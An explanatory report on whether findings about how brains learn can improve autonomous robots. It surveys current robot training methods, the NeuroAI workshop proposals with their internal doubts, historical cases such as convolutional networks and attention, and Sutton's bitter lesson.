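# Can findings about how brains learn be transferred to autonomous robots?

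## How robots learn today and what transfer from the brain would mean

In robot learning, engineers train a robot's behaviour from data or trial and error instead of programming it by hand. Neuroscientists study how animals and people acquire skills. Research that uses neuroscience to build AI, and AI to study brains, is called NeuroAI. One hope in this field is transfer, which means using a finding about brains to build a machine that learns or acts better than it otherwise would.

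Autonomous robots are a form of embodied AI, meaning AI systems that sense and act through a physical or simulated body. The workshop report *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) adds that such a system is in constant feedback with its surroundings, has to cope with delays between sensing and moving, and keeps one identity over time. Both a humanoid robot and a simulated mouse fit this description.

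Researchers disagree about how much robots need to borrow from the brain. Some think robots will need its learning principles. Others expect general methods with more data to be enough. Still others would copy only the brain's reward signals, or doubt that anyone can separate what a brain learns from the body it learns with. All of them are arguing about how to improve existing methods, so this section describes those methods first.

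### How a humanoid gets its skills

A robot's policy is the function that turns what the robot senses into its next action. Kadam and Parsa (2026) write it as $\pi(A_t \mid o_t)$ in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works. The observation $o_t$ combines camera images, an instruction in words and the robot's sense of its own joint positions (proprioception). The output $A_t$ is usually a "chunk" of several future actions. Chunks help because small errors accumulate. Every slightly wrong movement takes the robot a little further from the situations in its training data, and a policy that outputs several actions at a time has fewer chances to drift.

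To train a robot, engineers start with a vision-language model, a large network that has learned from web images and text to describe pictures and answer questions about them. Such a model can identify a dishwasher in a photograph and list what goes into it, but it cannot output arm movements. Engineers therefore train it further to output robot movements, which makes it a vision-language-action model, or VLA. The term dates from 2023 and the model RT-2, which wrote movements as text tokens so that the network could produce them the way it produces words. Many later designs add a smaller network just for the actions. World-action models, a competing family, mostly start from a video generator and learn to predict future camera frames together with the actions.

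The movements themselves come from imitation learning, which means training a policy to reproduce recorded demonstrations. Typically a person steers the robot through a task by remote control while the system logs the images, joint positions and commands. Training then adjusts the network's weights (the numerical strengths of its connections) so that the commands the person gave become as probable as possible, given what the sensors registered at the time. As a loss to be made small:

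$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t},\, C_t)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $D$ for the set of demonstrations, $a_{t:t+H}$ for the demonstrated chunk of actions, $o_{t-T:t}$ for the recent observations and $C_t$ for the instruction and any other context. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues) gives the same expression without the minus sign, as a quantity to maximise. The formula has no term for success, so a policy scores well by matching the demonstrator, whether or not the demonstrator succeeded.

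Many current models do not compute that probability directly and use a method called flow matching, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, set out compactly. Take a demonstrated chunk $a^1$ and some random noise $a^0$, and blend them:

$$a^w = (1-w)\,a^0 + w\,a^1, \qquad 0 \le w \le 1$$

The network receives the blend and learns to predict $a^1 - a^0$, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. On the robot, the computation starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted directions to a usable movement in a few steps. This indirect method is useful because people do the same task in different ways. If half the demonstrators reach round a cup on the left and half on the right, a network that predicts the average will drive the hand into the cup.

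The amount of demonstration data varies widely. *Helix*, from the American humanoid maker Figure, describes a model trained on about 500 hours of remote-controlled robot behaviour. It joins a vision-language model of 7 billion parameters to a movement policy of 80 million, and controls only the upper body. A separate model labelled each training clip with the command that would have led to the behaviour shown. Kadam and Parsa report about 10,000 hours of robot data for a 2024 model called π0, and 20,000 hours of first-person video filmed by people for a recent release in NVIDIA's GR00T line.

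Remote control suits arms and hands. It suits balance badly, since nobody can correct a humanoid's ankles by hand hundreds of times a second. For balance and walking, engineers mostly turn to reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error to obtain more reward. Formally, training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later reward count for less. The reward is just a number, and the engineers decide what earns it. In the successor model, which Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes, a balance controller called System 0 learns to track recorded human motion, which spared the company from inventing separate rewards for walking, turning and crouching.

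A robot learning to walk falls often, and robots are expensive, so it practices in simulation. Figure trained System 0, a small network of 10 million parameters, on more than 1,000 hours of human motion adapted to the robot's joints, using over 200,000 parallel simulated environments.

Then the controller has to work on a physical machine. No simulator gets friction, weight and motor lag exactly right, so engineers vary quantities like these at random from one simulated environment to the next, a technique known as domain randomisation. A controller that stays upright across all the variations has a fair chance of staying upright on a real floor, which amounts to one variation more. Figure reports that System 0 went directly from simulation to its robots. (Roboticists call this step "sim-to-real transfer". "Simulation-to-robot training" is the safer name here, because "transfer" already has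 a job.)

The finished Helix 02 runs three networks at different speeds. System 2, the slowest, processes the scene and the instruction and passes a compressed goal to System 1. System 1 combines that goal with input from the cameras, fingertip sensors and joints to compute targets for every joint 200 times a second. System 0 turns those targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second while keeping the robot balanced. In Figure's demonstration, a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher without human help, performing 61 actions in four minutes. The company published a video but no success rate, so it is unclear how often the robot succeeds.

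Other humanoids divide the work differently. According to *HITCH* (2026), some teams fine-tune one model on demonstrations of whole-body movement, while others train a model to send walking or posture commands to a lower-level controller. *HITCH* also notes that robots that learn motion from demonstrations often manage little beyond variations of the tasks they were trained on.

### What stays fixed after deployment

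In the standard approach, the weights of the vision-language model, the movement policy and the balance controller are all fixed once the robot is deployed. The inputs change from moment to moment, and some models keep a memory of recent events, but fumbling a cup on Monday does not change the weights the robot uses on Tuesday.

Fellous and colleagues, who advocate NeuroAI, point out that living things learn on many time scales, from the seconds a sense takes to get used to a stimulus to the years of lifelong learning. They contrast this with large language models, which have only two, a long pretraining and then use, during which no weights change. In *Neural Brain*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025) extend the criticism to robots and call most current models static.

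That was a fair description in 2025, but it now needs more qualification. *VLRLA* (2026) keeps the model's weights fixed but changes its behaviour by feeding it a growing memory of its past attempts and the rewards they earned. Wang and colleagues instead updated the weights centrally. They deployed one shared policy on 16 two-armed robots doing eight tasks, including restocking groceries and brewing tea. The robots sent back their successes and failures, along with occasional human corrections. A central learner retrained the policy on this experience and the older data, and redeployed it at intervals. The average success rate reached 95%, typically after a few hours of real-world practice. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) applies a similar idea to 96 robots, though people still label the outcomes and reset the scenes.

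However, updating a robot's policy does not automatically improve it. In *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026), a simulated robot with a frozen policy succeeded in 64.8% of held-out trials. Retraining the policy on a fixed schedule, without checking the result, raised success to 65.8%. Success rose to 73.8% when the system retrained only where its data could address a recurring failure, and adopted a new policy only after it had proved better.

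Robots can learn after deployment, in the sense that a fleet's policy improves with use. But the individual robots in Wang and colleagues' fleet still don't rewire themselves as they work, the way an animal's brain does. Researchers disagree about whether they would be any better if they did.

### Five things one could take from a brain

"Robots should learn more like brains" can mean at least five things, and evidence for one of them is seldom evidence for another.

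The most modest proposal is to copy training signals, which mark an outcome as good or bad. Fellous and colleagues suggest that artificial emotions to guide a machine's behaviour could be built on mechanisms for sensing painful or pleasurable stimuli. Another signal that could be copied is reward prediction error, the difference between the reward a learner receives or now expects and the reward it expected before.

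A learning rule is the procedure by which connections change once a signal has arrived. Liu and colleagues attribute predictive error correction to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that refines movement. An engineer might apply the same rule by having a robot adjust its connections as it works, based on the difference between its predicted and actual movement.

Architecture means the parts of a system and how they connect. The usual example is the motor system, where control is layered from the spinal cord, which works in milliseconds, up to the cortex, which handles long-term planning. Fellous and colleagues propose the same layering for robots.

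Developmental order is the order in which a learner encounters different things. Children learn about the world and their culture over many years. One question in the workshop report is whether language models should also go through a phase resembling early childhood, instead of being fine-tuned at the end of training.

Finally, engineers could design a robot's body and controller together, as bodies and brains evolved together, or change the computing hardware by running the controller on neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons and need very little power.

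Distinguishing these kinds of transfer prevents the common mistake of treating success in one as evidence for another. A neuromorphic chip that halves a robot's power consumption is a real success for brain-inspired hardware, but it doesn't show whether the brain's learning rules would work in robots.

### Three tests for a claimed transfer

The field has no agreed standard for deciding when a transfer has worked. From here on, this report uses three tests of its own, and readers may well want to weight them differently.

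The **source** of the idea must be a finding about the brain, and resemblance alone doesn't establish that. Helix 02's three layers resemble the brain's layered motor control, and the names "System 1" and "System 2" echo a well-known distinction in psychology between fast and slow thinking. But Figure says it split the first Helix in two because vision-language models are general but slow, while movement policies are fast but not general. Engineers with that problem could reach a layered design without using neuroscience. Artificial neural networks take their name from neurons, but that link is too loose to count, because it would make every robot described so far a case of transfer.

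The test for **specificity** is whether performance falls when the brain-derived part is removed and everything else stays the same, an experiment researchers call an ablation. IT之家's *人形机器人可“自主做家务”，Figure发布Helix 2.5模型* (2026) reports a similar comparison that doesn't involve a brain-derived part. Success in unfamiliar homes rose from 8% to 56% for Figure's newer model, Helix 2.5, when pretraining on human behaviour was the only thing that changed. Removing a brain-derived part is a weak test by itself, because a robot will probably get worse if it loses any working module. A stronger test is to replace the part with an ordinary module of the same size and see whether performance still falls.

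**Advantage.** Does the method beat the best standard method given equal data and computing? Robotics papers often make this hard to judge, because they tend to introduce a new design together with new data, a different pretrained model and a different training schedule. Kadam and Parsa cite SimVLA, a deliberately simple model with half a billion parameters and a standardised training recipe, which matched far larger models. The SimVLA paper argues that many reported gains are hard to separate from differences in training recipe. Beating a carelessly tuned rival is therefore very weak evidence for a brain-derived method. A method might also win with ten demonstrations but lose with ten thousand.

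A method can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose a rule copied from the cerebellum improves a robot's grip, and removing it makes the grip worse, but a standard method trained on the same data does equally well. The finding has then transferred, though it wasn't needed. A method that beats every rival is good engineering, but it isn't evidence for NeuroAI if its inventors made no use of brain research.

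### Three meanings of "human-like"

The word "human-like" causes similar trouble, because it covers three different claims.

It can mean equal task success, where the robot succeeds as often, works as fast or does the job as well as a person. This meaning is the easiest to measure, and robots are close on some tasks. For example, π0.7 folded a shirt on a type of robot for which it had no laundry training, and it matched the first attempts of expert human operators controlling the same machine.

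Transfer can mean that a robot has difficulty with the same things as a person, needs about as much practice, and fails in ways a person would recognise. Matching a person's success rate does not guarantee this. Kadam and Parsa describe a test of two 2024 models, OpenVLA and π0, that scored above 90% on a standard set of simulated tasks. When the testers moved the objects slightly from their training positions, both models fell to 0%. A person who could put a bowl on a plate nine times in ten would be unlikely to fail because the bowl was a few centimetres to the left. A later model did better, scoring 38% on one group of tasks.

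It can also mean having similar motives, such as hunger, curiosity or the wish for approval. Neither success nor familiar mistakes would show that a robot has such motives. When Figure calls System 0 "human-like", the company means the way the robot moves. It moves that way because the network learned to follow recordings of people, which contain their movements but not their reasons for moving.

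## The case that robots need principles taken from brains

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that chess and logic are hard for people but easy for computers, while walking, catching a ball and recognising a face are easy for people and very hard for computers. The case for NeuroAI starts from this mismatch. In *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023) observed that AI could beat anyone at chess, but nobody had built a machine that could effectively walk to the shelf, take down the chess set and lay out the pieces. The paper's 27 authors include prominent neuroscientists and the deep learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. They doubted that bigger versions of existing systems would close the gap, and proposed learning from animals that already have these skills.

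### An animal before a person

They propose a benchmark called the embodied Turing test. In Alan Turing's original test of 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. In the embodied version, an artificial animal, either a robot or a simulated body, passes if nobody can tell its behaviour from that of the living animal. The test depends on the species, so an artificial beaver might have to build a dam and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees. In 2023 no AI system came close to passing.

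One practical reason to start with animals is that neuroscientists have studied worms, flies, fish, rodents and monkeys for decades, filming their movements, measuring their bodies and recording from their neurons. Engineers could use the films to define each test and the neural recordings to design a controller that passes it. They would start with simple abilities, such as moving towards food and away from threats, then move on to harder ones, such as finding the way back to a place or deciding whether a meal is worth the danger.

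The other reason is that evolution has been refining animals' circuits for sensing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract thought, by Moravec's estimate, is less than 100,000 years old. Zador and colleagues infer that most of the work of reaching human-level intelligence is in matching animals' perception and movement, and that the remaining step would be "considerably smaller".

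That inference uses evolutionary time to judge how hard an ability is to engineer, and language models have made it look less reliable. Moravec held that abstract thought works only because much older sensory and motor knowledge supports it. If so, a system trained only on text should do badly at anything that involves the physical world. In a podcast interview with Middlebrooks, *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI* (2024), Zador recalled insisting to people at Google and DeepMind that a language model with no grounding in the world would never be any good, and admitted that he had been wrong. His trick question was what would go wrong with shoelaces made of uncooked spaghetti. An early version of ChatGPT struggled with it, but GPT-4 answered at length.

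Zador now thinks language is something like a closed system, which a machine can master without a body, and that it makes up a tiny part of what people do. Text turned out to be enough for conversation, which weakens the idea that engineers must reproduce an animal's abilities before they can build a machine that thinks. But it doesn't follow that text is enough for handling a wet plate, and much of his case about robots is unaffected.

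Zador and colleagues argue that AI researchers have reason to study brains because they want machines that can do what people do. Sceptics often object that aircraft engineers don't study birds. Zador and colleagues reply that some do, and that the comparison fails anyway because nobody needs an airliner to fly like a bird. An engineer who wanted a machine to fly through dense forest and land gently on a branch would be wise to study birds very closely.

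How widely this answer applies depends on what the builder means by "human-like." If a robot only has to match people's success at a task, any method that works will do. Zador also wants its mistakes to resemble human mistakes, which he thinks requires a system that works as much like a person as possible. He told Middlebrooks that people would be slow to accept a self-driving car with a better safety record than human drivers if it occasionally ran down a child whom anyone would have seen.

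Passing the embodied Turing test wouldn't show that anything had transferred from neuroscience. A team could in principle train a simulated mouse to pass it by ordinary imitation learning on thousands of hours of recorded mouse movement, without using any findings about the mouse's brain.

Zador's best evidence that animals have something robots lack comes from dogs. A Chihuahua weighs a few pounds and a Great Dane up to 200, yet the two can interbreed, so the genetic instructions for building their brains must be nearly the same. Both learn to control their bodies within months. When Zador's group trained a controller for a simulated body and then changed that body by 10% or 20%, the controller stopped working. He suspects that development takes an animal through a series of easier problems, each preparing it for the next. The result doesn't show how a controller trained with domain randomisation,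 the usual remedy for such fragility, would have done.

### Three gaps in current AI

In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation brought together about seventy researchers and programme managers for a workshop on NeuroAI. The workshop report, published by Fellous and colleagues in January 2026, contains open questions, an analysis of the field's strengths and weaknesses, and personal statements from participants. In April, a larger group that included Fellous and colleagues, with Zador as first author, condensed the discussions into a single argument. They wrote that current AI has three gaps that more data and computing are unlikely to close, and that neuroscience offers principles for addressing each.

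The most important gap here is physical. AI "passes the bar exam but cannot clear a dinner table", the group wrote in the April paper, and no existing system could crack an egg, separate the yolk and make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. The omelette is the better example, since Figure's dishwasher demonstration casts doubt on the first. A robot cook has to act continuously on noisy, partial information and use objects it has never handled before, and it cannot undo breaking an egg.

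One remedy the group proposes is to design a robot's body and controller together, as evolution did. The other is learning by prediction through interaction. In this theory, the brain constantly predicts what its senses will register next, given what the body is about to do, and learns by correcting its errors. Some evidence comes from the eye, where the cells that send signals to the brain respond most strongly when a scene departs from the expected pattern. The group qualifies the theory with the phrase "if this framework is approximately correct". It also suggests training robots in the order infants learn, first by watching, then by learning what their own movements cause, then by experimenting. World-action models already resemble the middle stage, but most grew out of video generators, so findings about infants had little to do with the resemblance.

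The January report also criticizes VLAs for working in discrete turns when a robot needs continuous control. This criticism applies better to RT-2 than to later models that generate smooth chunks of movement. It is harder to dismiss the report's other criticisms, that VLAs are expensive to train, tied to particular hardware and hard to certify as safe.

The gap in learning is that a model with frozen weights doesn't improve with experience, as a physician does with every patient. Fleet retraining has since narrowed this gap. The group's remedies include memory systems that learn at different speeds and chemical signals that control when learning happens. Noradrenaline, for example, signals novelty and shifts an animal from familiar strategies towards exploring new ones. A robot with an equivalent signal might keep its settings stable during routine work and learn quickly when something unfamiliar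 happens.

They also want layered control with a safe fallback. A person's hand pulls back from a hot pan before the cortex can plan a response, and this reflex frees the cortex to plan without constantly checking for burns. In a robot, the lowest layers would use control theory, with mathematical safety guarantees, and the upper layers would use learned policies. According to the group, most current robots have either a hand-designed hierarchy that is reliable but inflexible or a learned controller that is flexible but has no guarantees.

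Their last point about learning is that training a network from random weights is like building an organism from a random genome. Animals begin with useful wiring, such as cells in the visual cortex that detect edges, which grows from a compact set of genetic rules. Robot builders have partly abandoned starting from random weights, since a VLA starts from a pretrained model. However, that model has learned far more about how things look than about how to move.

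The remaining gap is in energy efficiency. The group estimates that training a leading language model takes about 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so it uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours over twenty years, or about 1/14,000 as much. The comparison is less fair than it looks because millions of people can use one trained model. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) also notes that researchers disagree about whether to count evolution as part of the brain's training.

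The group attributes much of the difference to hardware. Ordinary computers keep memory and processing apart, and moving data between them uses more energy than the arithmetic. In the brain, the same cells store and compute, and only about 0.1% of neurons are active at any moment. Neuromorphic chips imitate this by computing only when a signal arrives. The energy saved could be valuable for a battery-powered humanoid.

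The research goals follow from these diagnoses. For physical skill, the group wants robots with pain-like force and heat sensors that make them pull away, world models checked on real machines, and a standard layered operating system so laboratories can swap parts. For learning, they want networks that grow from genome-like rules, systems that represent their own uncertainty, and benchmarks that measure how gracefully a system copes when conditions change. For efficiency, they want a machine as capable as today's large computing clusters that draws less than a kilowatt.

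One project, building simulated animals, is meant to serve all three. Each simulation combines a realistic body with a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and their connections. Researchers have mapped the fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, and early simulations have produced plausible motor patterns. Mouse, monkey and human versions would follow.

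Some items on this list need no neuroscience. For example, the group also hopes for fleets of robots that pool their experience. Engineers have already built such fleets, but no animal can download what another has learned. Including this goal suggests that the roadmap is partly a list of things robots need, whether or not neuroscience can supply them.

### A reflex that learns slowly and acts fast

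The workshop papers describe most of their principles in broad terms. They describe only the vestibulo-ocular reflex in enough detail to show what an engineer might copy.

A reader who shakes their head while looking at this sentence can still read it. Balance organs in the inner ear detect the head's rotation, and the eyes turn the opposite way about 10 milliseconds later, which is far too fast for the cortex to be involved. The strength of the response is its gain, $g$, the speed of the eyes divided by the speed of the head. With the right gain, $g^*$, the image stays still on the retina. With the wrong one, it slips at a speed of

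$$s = (g^* - g)\,v$$

where $v$ is the speed of the head.

New glasses can change the gain a person needs, because lenses that magnify the scene also magnify its apparent motion. Suppose the old gain was 1.0 and the new glasses require 1.2. When the head turns at 100 degrees a second, the image now slips at 20 degrees a second, and the world seems to swim. The cerebellum detects this slip and adjusts the gain over hours to days. If it removes a fraction $\alpha$ of the remaining error in each session, then

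$$g_{n+1} = g_n + \alpha\,(g^* - g_n), \qquad \text{so} \qquad g_n = g^* - (g^* - g_0)(1-\alpha)^n$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the gain after ten sessions is $1.2 - 0.2 \times 0.9^{10}$, or about 1.13. The slip has fallen from 20 to about 7 degrees a second. (The numbers are an illustration and not measurements from a patient.)

Correcting only a tenth of the error at a time limits the effect of noise in the error signal. If one bad session makes the required gain look like 1.3 instead of 1.2, a learner with $\alpha = 0.1$ moves only 0.01 further than it should, while one that corrected the whole error at once would overshoot by 0.1.

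The workshop participants find the next step the most instructive. Once the cerebellum has learned the new gain, the setting moves to the vestibular nucleus, a cluster of brainstem neurons that carries out the reflex with very little delay. The cerebellum is then free to calibrate something else. According to the January report, the brain can also switch rapidly between learned settings when it recognises the situation, so someone who takes their glasses off doesn't need days to readjust.

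A robot controller built this way would have a fast loop that turns sensor readings into motor commands using stored settings, without doing any learning. A slower process running alongside it would compare intended movements with actual ones, gradually adjust the settings, and copy them into the fast loop once they had stabilised. If a humanoid's wrist motor wore out until it needed commands 20% stronger, the slow process would find the new setting over a few dozen sessions, and the robot would react as quickly as ever in the meantime. The robot could also store one setting for an empty hand and another for a hand holding a full kettle, and switch as soon as it picked the kettle up.

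Helix 02's balance controller resembles the fast half of this arrangement, but nothing updates its settings, so it relies on having been trained on a similar motor in simulation. The slow half isn't new to engineers either. Control theorists have long designed systems that adjust their own gains in response to error, which they call adaptive control. The reflex adds a handover from a slow learner to a fast pathway. Zador and colleagues describe a broader version, amortised control, in which movements that at first need slow planning gradually become automatic. Unlike most of the proposed principles, the handover is clear enough to build and then remove for comparison. It would take experiments to find out whether it beats a standard controller trained on a wide range of simulated motors, and the workshop papers offer it as a lesson rather than an experimental result.

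### Did AI's main advances come from neuroscience?

The argument for looking to the brain next rests partly on history. In the April paper, the group asserts that the major leaps in AI share "a common origin: neuroscience", and that each took a specific insight from a specific finding. If that were right, it would be a good reason to expect more advances from neuroscience. But one of their own examples counts against the claim, since they say the inventors of temporal-difference learning formalised the brain's dopamine signal independently. Convolutional networks and attention are better tests of the claim.

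Convolutional networks, which dominated computer vision for years, are a stronger example of a principle taken from brains. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from neurons in the visual cortex of cats. They found that some cells responded to light or edges in one small patch of the visual field, while others responded to more complex patterns. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network that arranged similar units in layers, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network derived from it to read handwritten digits.

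Such a network slides a small filter $w$ across an image $x$ and computes, at each position,

$$y_{i,j} = \sum_{a,b} w_{a,b}\; x_{i+a,\,j+b}$$

The same weights apply across the whole image, so a filter that detects vertical edges in one corner detects them in every corner. Sharing weights also makes training much less demanding, because a five-by-five filter has only 25 weights to learn. Learning a separate filter for each of the 9,216 positions in a 100-by-100-pixel image would require 230,400 weights.

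Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, points out that Hubel and Wiesel's cells responded to patches of the visual field that varied in shape and ranged from about 4 to 10 degrees across. Later work showed that the patches grow larger away from the centre of gaze. Sharing one filter across the whole image therefore contradicted the biology, but it made the networks practical. They were trained with backpropagation, which works out how each weight contributed to the error. Quanta Magazine notes that this method didn't come directly from neuroscience either. Zador grants some of this. He told Middlebrooks that, in hindsight, the useful idea was that an object stays the same object wherever it appears, and that someone might have reached it without studying cats, although it did come from studying them.

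Convolutional networks count as a real but loose transfer from brains. Engineers copied the layers of the cat's visual system and the way each cell responds to a small patch of the visual field, but left out details that hindered their designs.

Attention has a much weaker claim. By 2014, translation programs read a sentence, compressed it into a single list of numbers of fixed length, and produced the translation from that list. Lecture slides from the University of Colorado show the problem: quality fell as sentences got longer, apparently because one list could not hold everything. Dzmitry Bahdanau, then an intern, let the program look back at the source sentence instead. For each word of the translation, it gives every source word a weight and takes the weighted average:

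$$c_t = \sum_i \alpha_{t,i}\, h_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_{t,i} = 1$$

Here $h_i$ represents the $i$-th source word and $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the attention it receives while the program writes word $t$. The transformer, the architecture behind current language models and VLAs, uses a later version of this operation.

In an account published by Turing Post, Bahdanau said he first considered a scheme with two cursors, based on another engineer's speech model, and then tried a simpler one that worked but seemed inelegant. He got the idea of a learned search from remembering English translation exercises at school, in which his gaze moved back and forth between the two texts. That memory is an observation about human behaviour, but hardly a finding about the brain.

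The NeuroAI literature is divided on whether attention in AI models derives from the brain. In the April paper, the group counts it as brain-derived because the cortex must also allocate its resources selectively. The January report calls it "akin to" the way context affects cells in the visual cortex, which describes a resemblance, not an origin. In 2023 Zador and colleagues wrote only of loose inspiration. They cited, among other work, earlier vision models that imitate how an eye takes in a scene through a series of glimpses, and these have a better claim to a biological source than Bahdanau's method does. In 2024 Zador told Middlebrooks that transformers were "almost a counterexample" to NeuroAI. He saw very little in them that resembled a brain and attributed their success to how well they suit current graphics chips. His list of successes in The Transmitter's *NeuroAI*, from the same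 month, includes convolutional networks and reinforcement learning but not attention. Critics of the field agree with him about the lack of resemblance, and The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* stresses how "un-brain-like" transformers are.

Zador's view in 2024 was closer to the truth than his 2026 paper. This matters especially for robots, because most of their policies run on the architecture with the weakest link to neuroscience.

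Gershman concludes that AI researchers took loose inspiration from the brain while ideas "flowed mostly in the other direction". He suggests a more modest use for neuroscience. If engineers invent a method and neuroscientists later find something similar in the brain, the match is a hint that the method is worth pursuing. A roboticist could use such hints to choose between designs that score equally well on benchmarks. The hints would be useful, but they would not show that robots need designs taken from the brain.

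None of this shows that future transfers will fail. The April group can fairly say that neuroscientists now have complete wiring diagrams and recordings from thousands of cells at once, which Hubel and Wiesel did not have. But the case then depends much more on what researchers find with those tools than on past successes.

### Doubts inside the workshop

Some of the sharpest reservations come from people who attended. The January report lists too few success stories, or too few visible ones, among the field's weaknesses. Tobi Delbruck, who has built brain-inspired sensors and chips for decades, writes in his personal statement that "slavishly imitating the brain was holding us back" while ordinary digital electronics kept improving. He still expects that the principle of computing only when something changes will spread through phones and robots, but for robot brains he recommends the processors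 that phone makers already produce in huge numbers.

Brad Aimone, of Sandia National Laboratories, objects that researchers could find some justification in neuroscience for almost any pet theory, because the brain is so complicated and the data used to be so sparse. He thinks full connectomes and larger computers will now let the field discard the bad ideas, and he expects true brain-inspired algorithms soon. The control theorist John Doyle calls the mathematics of layered control the most glaring omission from the report. He also complains that neuroscientists elsewhere remain attached to theories of complexity that experts in other fields have debunked. Engineers who draw on neuroscience could adopt those theories too.

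Michael Stryker, a neurobiologist, thinks real intelligence needs a model of objects, space, time and causes, and that people also understand symbols and other minds. Neurobiologists, he writes, are "still clueless" about how the human brain does this. He still sees robotics as a promising route, because a robot must capture a good deal of physics to function in the world. On that view, neuroscientists might learn as much from robotics as roboticists learn from neuroscience.

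Terrence Sejnowski, one of the organisers, regards transformers as a good first step and would add fast-changing connections and a body. He suggests starting with something simpler than a humanoid, such as a self-driving car. Christopher Kanan, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester, questions whether AI has a single goal. He distinguishes machines that do economically valuable work from machines that think like people, and argues that only the latter need lifelong learning, an inner simulation of outcomes and some form of body. Kanan was writing about AI in general, but if his distinction holds for robots, a humanoid that only has to stack shelves may need to borrow very little from the brain.

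## The case that more data and computing make brain findings unnecessary

If a shelf-stacking humanoid needs little from the brain, that would fit a well-known reading of AI's history. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), one of the founders of reinforcement learning, reviewed 70 years of research and concluded that general methods that exploit computing power are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin". People who doubt that robots need neuroscience often start from his essay.

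### What the bitter lesson claims

Sutton's argument starts from the price of computing, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Researchers tend to work as if they will never have more computing than they have today. On that assumption, the obvious way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem. This helps at first. But within a few years far more computing becomes available, the hand-built program stops improving, and a simpler method that can use the extra computing overtakes it. Sutton thinks two kinds of method keep improving as computing grows: search, which works through huge numbers of possible moves or plans, and learning.

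A small calculation shows how quickly built-in knowledge can lose its value. Suppose it is worth as much as multiplying a program's computing by $m$, and the price of computing halves every $h$ years. A rival without the knowledge catches up, for the same money, after

$$t = h \log_2 m$$

years. If the price halves every two years, a tenfold advantage lasts less than seven years. (The numbers are an illustration and not Sutton's.) Sutton goes further, because he thinks built-in knowledge also tends to complicate a method until it can no longer use more computing.

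His evidence comes from four fields. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Twenty years later, Go programs also succeeded through massive search, combined with learning by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other features with networks that learn their own.

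In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton objects to building the contents of minds, such as people's ideas about space and objects, into machines, because the world is too complicated for anyone to write those contents down. He wants machines that can "discover like we can". A learning rule copied from the brain would be a general method for discovering things, so the essay gives no reason to reject it. Sutton's objection applies much more to a hand-drawn map of which brain region does what. The essay also doesn't argue for collecting data as such, although learning needs data.

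The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He pointed out that convolutional networks, a favourite example of learning over hand-building, work because people designed them to treat an object the same way wherever it appears in the picture. People also had to assemble and label the training images. He thinks researchers should count everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity.

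His point about cost matters more for robots than for chess. A chess program can play itself millions of times, so cheaper chips give it more experience. But a person steering a robot by remote control produces only one hour of data per hour of paid work, however cheap chips become. For the bitter lesson to apply to dexterous work, engineers need a source of experience that can grow without a matching increase in paid robot operators. Simulation is one candidate, and robot companies have recently bet on another, video of people doing their ordinary work.

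### Why Sutton is no advocate of simply scaling up

Sutton's views only partly support those companies. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he criticised language models because they learn from what people have written and not from their own experience. He argued that such a model learns to predict what a person would say next but has no goal in the outside world, so it can't use what happens there to judge whether it did well. Sutton wanted machines that act, observe the consequences and keep learning from them for as long as they operate.

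He was also unsure whether language models are an example of the bitter lesson, because they use enormous amounts of human knowledge as well as computing. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them. Like Zador, he regarded language as a thin layer over abilities that humans share with other animals, and he thought anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

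This criticism applies equally to a robot trained only to reproduce demonstrations. A company that scales up imitation expects recordings of people to be enough, while Sutton expects a general learning method to be enough if the machine gathers its own experience. The two positions are easy to confuse, since neither relies on detailed findings about the brain, but if imitation stops producing better robots, that would be evidence against only the company's position.

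### The shrinking debt to neuroscience

A related argument against NeuroAI is that its successes are old. The clearest, convolutional networks, dates from the 1980s, and the case that the attention mechanism behind today's models came from the brain is much weaker.

Sutton's 2019 essay mentioned convolution as one of the few assumptions that modern vision networks still build in. In 2020 a Google team led by Alexey Dosovitskiy dropped most of that assumption too. They cut each picture into patches and gave them to a transformer, which had to learn how the patches relate. The transformer did somewhat worse than convolutional networks of similar size when trained on about 1.3 million images, but better when pretrained on about 300 million. Convolution, a structure taken from the visual system, had helped when images were scarce but became unnecessary with enough of them.

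NeuroAI's supporters reply that ideas stopped coming from neuroscience because the measurements were poor, and that today's wiring diagrams and large-scale recordings could allow far more detailed borrowing. This is a fair explanation of why the trend might reverse, but it doesn't account for the example of convolution. Researchers dropped convolution because the network could learn something as good from enough data, not because the biology was wrong or too vague.

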